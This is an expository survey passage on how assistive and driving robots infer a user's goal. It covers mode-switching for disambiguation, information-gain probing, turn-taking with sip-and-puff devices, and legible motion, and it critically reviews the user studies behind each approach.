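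The missing starting belief matters when the robot is already fairly sure. If it gives the fork 95%, a forward press doesn't change that belief, yet the product is now 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.77. Forward-back mode therefore scores 0.77 in total, about what left-right mode scored at even odds, even though the robot can learn nothing from it. On the short-term part alone, it would now beat left-right mode, because a press to the right would make the robot less sure. The long-term part raises left-right mode's score to 1.15, so the robot still chooses it. However, $\Upsilon$ is a change per unit of distance, so its size depends on the unit. If one unit on the table is 10 centimetres and the program measures in centimetres, left-right mode's score drops to 0.59 and the robot picks forward-back mode. A designer can correct for this by adjusting $w$, but then the choice of mode depends on a number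 tuned by hand for each task.

With three or more goals, the short-term product can also be zero for an informative movement. Gopinath and Argall include the separation $\Lambda$ for cases where the top two goals stay level, but the formula multiplies $\Lambda$ by the lead $\Omega$, which is zero in those cases. Suppose a plate on the table is a third candidate, and some movement would take the belief from a third each to 48%, 48% and 4%. The robot would have almost ruled out one object, a gain of about 0.38 bits, but the product would still be zero. A score based on information gain avoids this problem because it compares the belief before and after each press and weights each press by its probability.

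The score also depends heavily on the inference rule that projects the belief. In the doctoral dissertation *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath (2022) tested two simple rules at 2,000 simulated hand positions. The goals were spread out along two axes, so movement along the third could do little to distinguish them. With a rule based on the direction of the user's command, the algorithm chose one of the two useful axes 95% of the time. With a rule based only on how close the hand was to each goal, it chose the unhelpful axis at 615 positions, more often than it chose either of the others. At another 360 positions, every goal had a confidence of zero, so the algorithm had no basis for choosing an axis.

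A simplification in the algorithm did better when tested. The robot simulates movement along single axes, whereas a joystick user can push diagonally. Gopinath applied random commands within the chosen mode, then recomputed the best mode from the new position. The best mode stayed the same 89% of the time with three goals and 86% with five. The choice is therefore fairly stable, though it could still be a poor one.

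### Eight people, a joystick and a head array

Gopinath and Argall tested the method in 2020 with eight people and a six-axis Kinova arm. Each person used both the two-axis joystick and the head array. In the reaching task, participants moved the robot's hand to one of five objects at a set orientation. In the pouring task, they emptied a cup into one of two containers and then put it down in one of two places. The robot blended in its own commands throughout, so the test compared only ways of choosing the mode. In the manual condition, participants did all the switching themselves. In the disambiguation condition, they could also press a button at any time to make the robot switch to the most revealing mode, and had to press it at least once per trial.

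Before the test, participants trained for about half an hour, and the researchers told them that the robot would choose a mode that helped it work out their goal. Each person did three manual trials and five disambiguation trials for every combination of task and device. The study had 96 manual trials and 160 disambiguation trials in total.

The main measure was the number of button presses, which included mode switches and requests for disambiguation. With the head array, people pressed significantly fewer buttons in the disambiguation condition. With the joystick, they made significantly fewer mode switches, but their requests offset this reduction. Task completion times did not differ. People tended to make their requests early in a trial, though with the head array the requests were spread more evenly. In the survey, participants rated their agreement that the robot's modes made the task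 easier at 4.88 out of 7, and that they liked those modes at 5.00. Most preferred having the option to request disambiguation, but only four of the eight called it user-friendly.

The joystick result is what we would expect from the fork and the mug. Without help, a user who wants the mug and starts in forward-back mode needs one mode switch. With disambiguation, they need one request and, if the robot then supplies the forward movement, no switch. Either way, they press a button once. The benefit is that the user no longer has to steer the four forward steps, which a count of switches and requests leaves out. On the head array, by contrast, the user has to cycle through seven modes. If the cycle runs one way, reaching another mode takes 3.5 presses on average, and one request replaces all of them.

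This suggests another explanation for the head-array result. A button that jumped straight to any reasonable mode might also have saved presses, whether or not that mode revealed the user's goal. If disambiguation worked as intended, the robot should have become confident sooner and taken a larger share of the control. Its average share was 0.27 in the disambiguation trials and 0.25 in the manual ones, which is not a significant difference. To separate the two explanations, the study would have needed a condition in which the same button chose a mode by some other rule.

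The robot's computing delay may explain the time result. It took 2 to 2.5 seconds to compute each mode, in trials that lasted roughly 10 to 40 seconds. When Herlant and colleagues timed people changing modes by hand on a Kinova joystick, the average ranged from about 1 to 3 seconds, depending on the modes. A request therefore took about as long as the switch it replaced. The delay looks fixable. Gopinath and Argall suggest computing the best modes in advance for many hand positions, goal layouts and beliefs, so that the robot can look them up during the task.

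Some participants requested a mode and then switched out of it without giving any commands. The robot got no evidence, and the user had waited two seconds for nothing. Gopinath and Argall suspect that people did not understand how their commands in that mode would help the robot. In the mug example, four-fifths of the distance is straight ahead, but when the user asks for help, the robot takes away forward control. Unless the user remembers why, the obvious response is to switch back.

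### Could the success gap be chance?

People completed 148 of 160 trials with disambiguation (92.5%) and 94 of 96 without it (97.9%), which leaves 12 failures with it and 2 without. If the method made no difference, the 14 failures would be expected to split about 9 to 5. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one about 9% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.09), so the gap is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. Even this p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the test assumes that the 256 trials are independent. They come from only eight people, and one person who struggled with pouring could account for several failures.

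The gap still deserves attention. Thirteen of the 14 failures occurred in the pouring task, so the failure rate there was around 14 or 15% with disambiguation and between 2 and 4% without. Gopinath and Argall also saw the stronger trend towards fewer button presses in that task. An unexpected mode or a two-second wait could plausibly disrupt someone holding a full cup more than someone reaching across a table. A study of eight people is too small to settle whether the difference is real, but if it is, it would matter more to a user pouring hot tea than saving a few button presses.

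The study therefore suggests that, with a very limited device, a button that selects a mode for the user reduces mode switching, and that people like having it. It remains unclear whether the reduction comes from better goal inference and whether the button helps people with motor impairments, whom Gopinath and Argall planned to include in a later, larger study. The extra button is itself a difficulty for that group, since someone who steers with a headrest may have no reliable way to press it.

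### The earlier pilot

The 2017 work included a pilot on a real arm, which Gopinath and Argall described only as promising. Argall's project poster, *Learning Control Sharing Strategies for Assistive Cyber-Physical Systems*, appears to describe the same pilot. Four members of the laboratory used a joystick and a head array, and each trial began in either a random mode or the most revealing one. People switched modes fewer times and finished sooner when they began in the most revealing mode.

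This design was better in one respect. The two conditions differed only in which mode the robot chose, so a shortcut button could not explain the result. Users also didn't have to make a request or wait for a computation in the middle of the task, which may be why time fell here and not in 2020. But there were only four participants, and they worked in the laboratory that developed the method. People who know that the robot can infer what they want from a sideways push are likely to give one promptly. The 2020 participants, who sometimes abandoned the mode they had asked for, probably better represent how new users would behave.

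### Switching to save time

A robot can also change modes just to save the user the trouble. Herlant and colleagues had a robot switch to whichever mode would get the user to the goal fastest. They averaged how long people took to press a key and to change modes, then used these times with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, to compute the fastest path from every position in each mode. This gave them a map of the best mode at each position. The method requires a known goal.

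The map described people's habits well. In the online task with a dot and two arrow keys, fifteen participants were in the time-optimal mode 93% of the time in an open space, 91% with a diagonal tunnel and 73% among scattered obstacles. When the researchers made each mode switch take a second or two, some people took a longer route around an obstacle to avoid switching.

Thirteen other people then tried the dot task with the robot switching modes for them. In one version they could override its switches freely, and in another the robot restored its own choice after every step. They preferred both versions to manual switching (p = 0.004) and rated their comfort with the robot's switches at 5.9 out of 7. The first switch startled many of them, but they rarely overrode the robot's choice, and some altered their path to get more help. They were no faster than with manual switching, which Herlant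 and colleagues found unsurprising, since the robot made the switches people would have made anyway.

On the table with the fork and the mug, the two methods switch modes at different points. If the goal is known to be the mug, both modes are equally fast at (0,0), because the user needs four forward steps, one sideways step and one switch, whichever direction comes first. A time-optimal robot would leave the user in forward-back mode until (0,4) and switch there. It could do this even if the goal were unknown, because the fork and the mug both require left-right mode at that point. A disambiguating robot switches at (0,0), before the user has any reason of their own to want the change.

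The warm reception of time-optimal switching doesn't carry over to disambiguation. Herlant's participants accepted switches that matched their own plans, and one remarked that the robot had switched exactly when they would have. But disambiguation is most useful when it departs from the user's plan, since a user who was already about to reveal the goal needs no help. If the robot then fails to supply the forward movement, the user also has to switch back. A better rule would subtract this expected trouble from the value of the evidence, but the score $D_m$ has no term for it.

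### Fewer switches without inferring the goal

Tao, Yang and colleagues (2025) criticize both methods in *LAMS*. They argue that disambiguation relies on recognizing intent, which is still an unsolved problem, and that the search behind time-optimal switching becomes impractical for an arm with many joints. Herlant and colleagues had acknowledged the second difficulty themselves. In their alternative, also called LAMS, Tao, Yang and colleagues give a language model (GPT-4o) a written description of where the robot's hand and the objects are, and the model predicts which movement each joystick direction should control. The system does this at the start and whenever the user pauses for 1.5 seconds, and it turns the user's manual corrections into written rules for next time.

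Ten people used LAMS to pour water from a bottle and to shelve a book. By their third attempt, they made 3.9 manual switches when pouring, 71% fewer than with ordinary grouped modes, and 3.3 when shelving, 64% fewer. When users needed to turn the hand sideways or roll it, LAMS offered the right movement only 40 to 50% of the time. Each task had a fixed order of objects, such as bottle and then bowl, so the study did not test what happens when the robot cannot tell which of two objects the user wants. LAMS predicts the user's next movement but does not estimate their goal, so it cannot provide the goal estimate that a robot needs to blend its own commands with the user's.

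In *Point and Go*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) similarly complain that a user's intent or a list of possible goals is hard to obtain in practice. They redesigned the control modes instead. In their main mode, tilting the joystick sideways turns the robot's hand to point in a new direction, and tilting it forward moves the hand in that direction. Eleven non-disabled people did three kitchen tasks, averaging 7.4 mode switches and 77 seconds with the new modes, compared with 11.1 switches and 112 seconds with standard modes.

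This layout might also reveal goals early, although Wang and colleagues did not measure that. To fetch the mug, a user would point the hand to the right before pushing forward, so the first movement would distinguish the mug from the fork without any mode switch or request. However, the layout needs a three-axis joystick. A head array commands one movement at a time, so pointing the hand and moving it forward would be in separate modes, and the robot would again have to choose which to offer first.

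## Moving the robot to where the next input says more

Switching the control mode changes which movements the user can command next. The robot can also move its hand to a position from which users with different goals would steer more differently. For example, someone who wants the fork and someone who wants the mug may press the same button when the hand is in one position but opposite buttons when it is in another. If the robot has too little evidence to tell which one the user wants, it can move its hand to the second position and wait for the next press.

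To compare spots, the robot needs to estimate how much it would learn from a press at each one. Gopinath and Argall's score for control modes instead measured how confident the robot would become, and it gave credit for some presses from which the robot would learn nothing. Information gain measures the expected learning directly and gives no credit for those presses.

### Entropy and information gain

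Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is:

$$H(b)=-\sum_g b(g)\log_2 b(g)$$

Entropy is measured in bits because the logarithm is base 2. When the fork and the mug are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. It falls to 0.47 bits when their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and to 0 when the robot is certain. Four equally likely objects would give 2 bits.

Information gain is the expected fall in entropy from seeing the next input. Write $s$ for the hand's position together with the control mode, and $b_u$ for the belief after input $u$. Then

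$$I(s)=H(b)-\sum_u P(u\mid s)\,H(b_u),\qquad P(u\mid s)=\sum_g b(g)\,P(u\mid s,g)$$

At (0,0) in left-right mode, starting from a 50/50 belief, the user is equally likely to press "left" or "right", and either press shifts the belief to 90/10. This reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. In forward-back mode, every press leaves the belief at 50/50, so the gain is 0.

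The gain is an average and is never negative, but a single press can increase the robot's uncertainty. If the robot assigns the fork a probability of 95% and the user presses "right", the entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.91 bits.

The same quantity has a second form, called mutual information:

$$I(s)=\sum_g b(g)\sum_u P(u\mid s,g)\,\log_2\frac{P(u\mid s,g)}{P(u\mid s)}$$

The logarithm is zero wherever users with a given goal give an input exactly as often as users in general. To gain information, the robot has to find a place where the two frequencies differ.

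On the table, such places are straight ahead. With the same user model as before, a press in left-right mode gives 0.53 bits of information at (0,0), 0.69 at (0,1), 0.85 at (0,2) and 0.97 at (0,3). A wrong press is a bigger setback near the objects, so a noisily rational user makes fewer wrong presses there.

An unreliable device limits how much the robot can gain by moving. Suppose the device misreads 20% of presses as the opposite one. A press from a user who wants the fork then registers as "left" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74, and the gain at (0,0) falls from 0.53 to 0.17 bits. Moving the hand to (0,3) raises the gain only to 0.27 bits, and no position can raise it above 0.28, because the device would misread a fifth of the presses even if the user never made a mistake.

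### What the user meant and what the device registered

*Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control* (Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, 2022) includes device errors in the robot's calculation. Its model traces a command from the user's goal to the signal that reaches the robot. For example, a sip-and-puff user who wants a mug decides to move right, recalls which kind of puff does that, and tries to produce it. They might choose a poor movement, remember the wrong puff, or blow too softly.

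If $a$ is the movement or mode switch the user decides on, $\phi_i$ the sip or puff they intend and $\phi_m$ the one the device measures, the user model becomes

$$P(\phi_m\mid s,g)=\sum_a\sum_{\phi_i}P(\phi_m\mid\phi_i)\,P(\phi_i\mid a)\,P(a\mid s,g)$$

Gopinath and colleagues measured the first two terms for each participant by showing them a movement and asking which sip or puff would command it, then naming a sip or puff and asking them to produce it. For the last term, they assumed the user takes the best action for the goal with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise acts at random. The best action is the one that keeps the distance and the number of mode switches low.

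This model assumes that users err at the same rate everywhere, so a left-right press is equally informative all along the line from (0,0) to (0,3), and the robot has no reason to move forward for evidence. The noisily rational model instead assumes that users err less often near the objects, which is why the gain rose on the way to (0,3).

A mode switch also counts as evidence in the model. If the hand is at (1,0) in left-right mode, it is already in line with the mug. A user who wants the mug would therefore switch modes, while one who wants the fork would press "left". The switch suggests the mug before the user has moved the hand.

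Gopinath mapped the gain over a 15-by-30 grid with three goals. In the most informative squares, users would take a different action for each goal: move in one direction, move in the opposite direction, or switch modes. Large areas beyond the horizontal and vertical limits of the group of goals had a gain of zero, because users would take the same action for all three.

### Adding distance to the score

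A robot in one of those empty areas sees no difference between the neighbouring squares and has nothing to steer by. Gopinath and colleagues therefore subtracted a distance term:

$$D(s)=I(s)-\lambda\sum_g b(g)\,\lVert g-q\rVert$$

Here $q$ is the hand's position, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily distance counts. The robot picks the state with the highest $D(s)$. It may get there by moving, switching modes, or both.

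The added term is the expected distance to the goal, which the simple version of hindsight optimization minimizes. With a very large $\lambda$, the robot acts much as it would under that method, and with $\lambda=0$ it looks only for evidence about the goal. The table below scores four states when the fork and the mug are equally likely to be the goal, assuming the noisily rational user and a reliable device.

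| Hand | Mode | Information gain (bits) | Expected distance | $D$ with $\lambda=0.1$ | $D$ with $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Forward-back | 0 | 4.12 | -0.41 | -4.12 |
| (0,0) | Left-right | 0.53 | 4.12 | 0.12 | -3.59 |
| (0,1) | Forward-back | 0 | 3.16 | -0.32 | -3.16 |
| (0,1) | Left-right | 0.69 | 3.16 | 0.37 | -2.48 |

If the robot can both move and switch modes, it steps forward and changes to left-right mode at either setting of $\lambda$. If it can do only one of the two, it switches modes with $\lambda=0.1$, but with $\lambda=1$ it steps forward and learns nothing from the next press. As with Gopinath and Argall's score, the balance depends on the unit of length.

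Gopinath and colleagues checked the score in 100 simulations with 3 to 30 goals. It always picked the state with the largest expected gap between the two leading goals after one step. This confirms that the calculation works as intended, but not that the chosen states are informative with real people, because the benchmark also comes from the robot's model of the user.

### Taking turns

When a person and a robot steer at the same time, the person has trouble telling which part of the motion is the robot's. Gopinath and colleagues had them take turns instead. This also lets the user rest, which helps with a tiring device such as a sip-and-puff straw.

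During the user's turn, the robot updates its belief from each sip or puff and blends in its own commands. The turn passes to the robot once the user has given no command for about 1.5 to 2 seconds. The robot then compares the entropy of its belief with a threshold $\kappa$:

- If the entropy is above $\kappa$, the robot goes to the nearby state with the highest $D(s)$.
- Otherwise, it moves part of the way towards the likeliest goal and leaves the control mode alone.

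Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.8 bits. At 50/50 the entropy is 1 bit, so the robot looks for evidence. One press from a reliable device lowers the entropy to 0.47, and the robot heads for the goal on its next turn. After one press from the device that misreads a fifth of its inputs, the entropy is still 0.83, so the robot looks for more evidence.

The user cannot interrupt the robot's turn. This is harmless on a screen, but it would be hard to justify with a robot arm carrying hot tea.

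### Nine people with a sip-and-puff device

Nine people tested the method in a simulation. They used the straw to steer a point robot that could move horizontally, move vertically and rotate, with one control mode for each. Each trial had three or four possible goals, and the robot started on the opposite side of the workspace from them. Each person completed 48 trials (432 in all), half with disambiguation and half with a comparison system.

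The comparison system took turns and blended commands in the same way, but on its own turn it always moved towards the most likely goal. If several goals were tied, it moved towards their average position. It moved a random distance within the same small neighbourhood that the disambiguating robot searched.

With disambiguation, people switched modes less often (p < 0.01), took fewer turns (p < 0.001), spent a smaller share of each trial operating the robot (p < 0.001) and finished sooner (p < 0.05). They succeeded in 93.05% of trials, compared with 90.2% with the comparison system (about 15 failures against 21), a difference that chance could easily produce. Scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, averaged 32.75 with disambiguation and 34.45 with the comparison system, which was not a significant difference.

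This is better evidence for active disambiguation than the 2020 arm study, partly because the robot acted without being asked, so requests for help could not offset the reduction in mode switches. However, the p-values are probably too small, because the Kruskal-Wallis test assumes independent samples and every participant contributed many trials to both conditions.

Users may have switched modes less often partly because the robot did some of the switching for them. Only the user's switches were counted, and the disambiguating robot could switch modes on its own turn, while the comparison system only moved on its turns. A robot that switched modes for convenience, as in the work of Herlant and colleagues, might also have lowered the count. The shorter completion times are harder to explain this way, but a comparison system that moves a random distance is a weak baseline. Hindsight optimization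 would have been a stronger one.

With disambiguation, the robot took a larger share of the control when it was helping towards the correct goal (p < 0.01), so it seems to have been more confident when its inference was right. But the fraction of time it spent helping towards the correct goal did not differ significantly with and without disambiguation.

The blending rule may also have favoured the method. With four goals, the robot started helping when one goal's probability passed 27.5%, and it took its maximum share of the control, 80%, once a goal passed 30%. A slight lead for the wrong goal was therefore enough for the robot to take most of the control and work against the user. Identifying the right goal early helps a lot under such a rule, and probably less under a more cautious one.

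### Why people rated the comparison system as more helpful

After each block of trials, participants rated statements about the robot. They rated disambiguation higher for how easily the robot worked out where they wanted to go. But they rated the comparison system higher for having "helped me move the robot towards the desired goal more effectively". Gopinath and colleagues report average ratings but no significance test for this difference, and with nine participants it could be noise.

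The result would not be surprising, though. The comparison system moved towards a goal on every turn. All the goals lay on the far side of the workspace at the start of a trial, so even a move towards the wrong one usually looked like progress. A disambiguating robot might instead step sideways or only change the mode. Its benefit came on the user's next turn, when blending supplied more of the movement, and people may well have credited that to their own steering.

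If this explanation is right, people judge help by what the robot visibly does on its turn, and they underrate help that makes their own later commands more informative. Gopinath and colleagues recommend more training, so that users know what to expect from the robot's moves. A designer could also raise $\lambda$, which makes those moves look more like progress but yields less evidence about what the user wants.

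### Seeking evidence while the user is busy

Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy*, had already proposed moving a robot to states where the user's input would be more informative about their goal. Their framework weighs such moves against moves towards the goal the robot has inferred so far.

The study tested the balanced system with people who were doing something else at the same time. This is a sensible test because distracted users give fewer commands, so the robot has to infer more from each one. The study compared ordinary teleoperation with two kinds of shared autonomy: the balanced system and a conventional one that only pursued the inferred goal. With both kinds of shared autonomy, the robot's belief settled on the user's goal faster than in teleoperation, and people finished their tasks sooner.

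Brooks and Szafir report trade-offs between the two, with no overall advantage for the balanced system. Their results therefore support shared autonomy for busy users more strongly than they support seeking evidence.

### Cars that test other drivers

The most explicit probing comes from research on driving. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) wanted an autonomous car to find out whether another driver was paying attention. Their car edges into the other driver's lane and observes the response, instead of updating its estimate from passive observation alone.

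The car's reward at each step is

$$r_R=H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})+\lambda\,r_{\text{goal}}$$

The first part is the fall in entropy about whether the driver is attentive or distracted. The second, $r_{\text{goal}}$, covers ordinary driving aims such as avoiding collisions. Without it, the car would choose dangerous manoeuvres because it learns the most from them.

To plan a probe, the car has to predict the driver's reaction. Sadigh and colleagues assume that the driver knows the car's plan $u_R$ over a short horizon and picks the response $u_H^*$ that maximizes their own total reward $R_H$. At that response, the derivative of $R_H$ with respect to the driver's controls is zero, and it has to stay zero if the car alters its plan slightly. Differentiating this condition shows how the response would shift:

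$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

The car can then adjust its plan step by step until attentive and distracted drivers would react as differently as possible, subject to the driving reward. It carries out the first part of the plan, watches the driver and plans again.

Nobody had programmed the resulting behaviour by hand. On a highway, the car nudged into the neighbouring lane or braked lightly when another driver was behind it. At an intersection, it inched forward. An attentive driver would slow down or move away, while a distracted one would carry on.

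Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. With active probing, the car assigned a higher probability to the driver's true state, attentive or distracted, than it did with passive estimation (p < 0.0001). When a driver seemed distracted, the car backed off by returning to its lane or braking less.

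Across all active and passive trials, the probability of "attentive" averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These figures compare the two kinds of driver, so they do not measure how much probing added. The test statistics are in the thousands, which is implausible for eight independent people and suggests that the analysis counted many moments from the same drive as separate observations. The passive car was also a weak baseline, because at the intersection it stayed where it was and gave the driver nothing to react to.

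In the longer *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues report that probing also made the car more efficient. They used the same kind of planner to influence drivers in chosen ways, such as getting them to change lanes or go first at an intersection. A model that predicts how people will react to the robot is therefore useful both for learning about them and for influencing what they do.

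Sadigh and colleagues expected their method to work for shared autonomy too, where the robot would deliberately commit to one goal and watch whether the user objected. On the table, it might step towards the fork, but under the standard user model this makes the next input less informative. At (-1,0) the hand is directly in line with the fork, so a user who wants the fork has no reason to prefer "left" or "right", and the information gain of a left-right press falls from 0.53 to 0.26 bits. Committing to a goal helps only if users react to what the robot seems to be doing, and a model based on the hand's position leaves out such reactions. The driving model includes the car's plan because drivers do react to other cars.

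Later driving research uses the same basic method. In simulation, *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) found that probing improved both the driver's experience and overall performance compared with passive learning. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) extends the method from individuals to groups.

### How probing goes wrong

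How useful a probe is depends on how well the robot predicts people's responses to it. In the driving study, the researchers modeled a "distracted" driver as an ordinary driver who puts less weight on avoiding collisions. A real person on a phone probably cares about collisions as much as anyone but notices the danger late, and so may brake hard at the last moment. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, warns that robots can endanger people by relying on inaccurate models learned from data.

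The probe can also make the model wrong. Suppose a sip-and-puff device uses the same puff for "forward" in one mode and "right" in the other. The robot switches to left-right mode to learn more, but 30% of the time the user misses the change and puffs to go forward. The robot then registers "right" whatever the goal. A user who wants the fork now produces "right" 37% of the time instead of 10%, and the information gain drops from 0.53 to 0.28 bits. After a "right", the probability that the user wants the mug is 72%, but the robot computes 90% and sets off for the mug.

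Gopinath and colleagues measured each person's error rates before the turn-taking began, so those rates would not reveal this problem. Their display did show the active mode, which should have helped. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) makes the general point that an automated vehicle that interacts with its driver helps to shape the behaviour it observes, so whether established findings apply depends on how the observations came about.

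Probing may also change how people behave. Sadigh and colleagues assume that a driver's state stays fixed, but they note that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car keeps nudging into the lane. The 2023 simulation study makes the same assumption and identifies it as one to relax. For assistive robots, Javdani (2017) extends hindsight optimization in *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy* to learn how users' behaviour changes with assistance. A robot that probes needs this learning even more, because it acts specifically to get a reaction.

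Looking only one press ahead causes a different failure. Suppose the mug is full, and the robot should not pick it up before it is 95% sure. With the device that misreads a fifth of its inputs, one press towards the mug brings the belief to 74%, a second to 89% and a third to 96%. The first press alone would not change what the robot should do, so a robot that weighs time saved against time spent for each press separately would never start collecting evidence. Scoring in bits avoids this problem, because the first press already provides 0.17 bits, but it also rewards evidence that isn't worth the delay. Planning several presses ahead would deal with both problems, but Gopinath and colleagues chose to avoid the extra computation.

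Finally, the user may take a probe for a mistake. Suppose the hand started at (1,0) and the user has pressed "forward" three times, so that it is at (1,3), one step short of the mug. Those presses fit both goals almost equally well, so the robot's belief is still close to 50/50. If the user pauses, the most informative nearby state is (0,4) in left-right mode, midway between the objects, where the next press would show almost conclusively which one the user wants. The robot therefore moves the hand diagonally to the left, just as the user was about to reach the mug.

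This adds no presses for a user who wants the mug, who now needs one "right" instead of one "forward". But the robot appears to have chosen the fork, and a user who sees that may stop trusting it or start fighting it. Javdani and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of conflict.

A user who wants the fork can be misled in a less obvious way. They see the hand move towards the fork, conclude that the robot has identified their goal, and wait for it to finish. But the robot has not identified the goal yet and still needs them to press before it can do so.

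Users cannot tell whether the robot is moving to probe their intent or because it has already decided what they want, so more accurate probabilities would not solve this problem. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept probing, but they expected some to react badly. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020), a later study of on-screen displays, found that users gave up control willingly only when the display made the robot's assistance both more legible and more predictable.

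## Legible motion and predictable motion

Researchers first studied how a robot's movement reveals its goal in a simpler setting than shared autonomy. The robot has a goal of its own, and a person watches it without steering and tries to tell what it is reaching for. (In shared autonomy, as Liu and colleagues point out, the robot would have to reveal its belief about the user's goal instead.)

For this simpler setting, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion, which an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare these properties to handwriting. The everyday scrawl in a diary is predictable because the writer's friends expect it, but it is hard to read.

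If the mug is the only object on the table, a straight reach for it is both predictable and legible. With the fork there too, the two properties conflict. Anyone who knew the goal would still expect the straight reach, but the first half of that motion fits a reach for the fork almost as well. Swinging the hand out to the right would rule out the fork sooner, but it would surprise someone who knew the robot was reaching for the mug.

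### How an observer guesses the goal

To choose a legible path, the robot needs a model of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect robots to move efficiently, an idea they take from psychology. In their model, the probability an observer assigns to a path $\xi$ is proportional to $\exp(-C[\xi])$, where $C[\xi]$ measures how inefficient the path is. This resembles the noisily rational user model, except that here the person is modelling the robot.

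Suppose the hand has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$. The observer's probability for each goal $G$ follows in three steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to $P(\xi_{S\to Q}\mid G)\,P(G)$, where $P(G)$ is the probability of the goal before the hand moves.
2. $P(\xi_{S\to Q}\mid G)$ is the share of all paths from $S$ to $G$, weighted by their probabilities, that begin with the stretch the observer has seen.
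3. Adding up every possible path is impractical, so the robot uses only the cheapest one. Write $V_G(Q)$ for the cost of the cheapest path from $Q$ to $G$.

This gives

$$P(G\mid\xi_{S\to Q})=\frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\big(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]-V_G(Q)\big)}{\exp\big(-V_G(S)\big)}\,P(G)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula compares the cost of reaching $G$ by way of the observed stretch with the cost of going there directly. The cost of the observed stretch is the same for every goal, so it cancels. What remains is $V_G(S)-V_G(Q)$, or how much closer the hand has come to each goal.

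The simplest cost is path length, which *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses with this formula. Halfway along the straight path to the mug, the hand is at (0.5, 2). It started 4.12 units from both objects and is now 2.06 from the mug and 2.50 from the fork, so it has come 2.06 units closer to one and 1.62 closer to the other. If both were equally likely at the start,

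$$P(\text{mug})=\frac{e^{2.06}}{e^{2.06}+e^{1.62}}=0.61$$

The hand could instead travel straight to (1.5, 2) and then straight to the mug. At (1.5, 2) it would again be 2.06 units from the mug, but 3.20 from the fork, and the observer would give the mug a probability of 0.76. The whole path would be 4.56 units long, about 11% longer than the direct one.

The legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement. Write $p(t)$ for the probability that the observer gives the robot's actual goal at time $t$, and $T$ for the time at which the movement ends:

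$$\text{legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int_0^T (T-t)\,p(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}$$

The weight $T-t$ makes early moments count more, since an observer gains little from recognising the goal just before the hand reaches it. At constant speed, the straight path scores 0.58 for legibility and the bent one 0.64. The predictability score is $\exp(-C[\xi])$, and the bent path's score is 0.65 times the straight path's.

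These figures are useful for comparing paths, but they don't predict what real people would guess. Even when the hand reaches the mug, the formula still gives the fork a 12% chance, because a two-unit detour is not very surprising on this scale. If one unit is 10 centimetres and the program measures path length in centimetres, the halfway figure for the straight path rises from 0.61 to 0.99, and exaggeration looks pointless. A designer therefore has to fit the scale to real observers. Some dependence on scale is reasonable, though. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that short reaches need more exaggeration, because a robot that has moved only a little could still switch to the other object with little extra travel. Halving every distance on the table would lower the 0.61 to 0.55.

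### The first experiment

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether the two properties conflict in practice. Participants watched slowed-down videos of three characters reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The characters were a dot, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a human whose head was out of frame. Each character made two reaches, one that scored higher on predictability and one that scored higher on legibility. The legibility scores of HERB's two reaches were fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.63.

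To measure legibility, the researchers asked people to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored 0, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came. The legible reaches averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73 (p = 0.019), while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The effect was small, with the type of reach accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores. It was also weaker for the human than for the dot and HERB. People guessed the human's goal accurately but waited longer to guess, perhaps because they have firm expectations of how humans move.

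To measure predictability, the researchers told other participants the goal and asked them to draw the path they expected. They then watched the reach and rated how well it matched that path, from 1 to 7. The predictable reaches scored 0.8 points higher on average. The difference was clear for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa report it for the human too, although the p-value they give is 0.28, presumably a misprint.

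The prediction failed for HERB, whose legible reach matched people's expectations at least as well as its predictable one. The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come in from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected the same path because they thought a robot would be more careful than a person. A third thought HERB would move one joint at a time, a fourth thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth thought it would push against the other object for support.

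So the cost function the researchers assumed was wrong for HERB, but the robot's legible reach still helped people guess the goal, perhaps partly by luck. If people expect HERB to swing out to the right whenever it reaches for the object on the right, the curved reach matches what they expect and also makes the goal clear.

### Why a robot needs a limit on exaggeration

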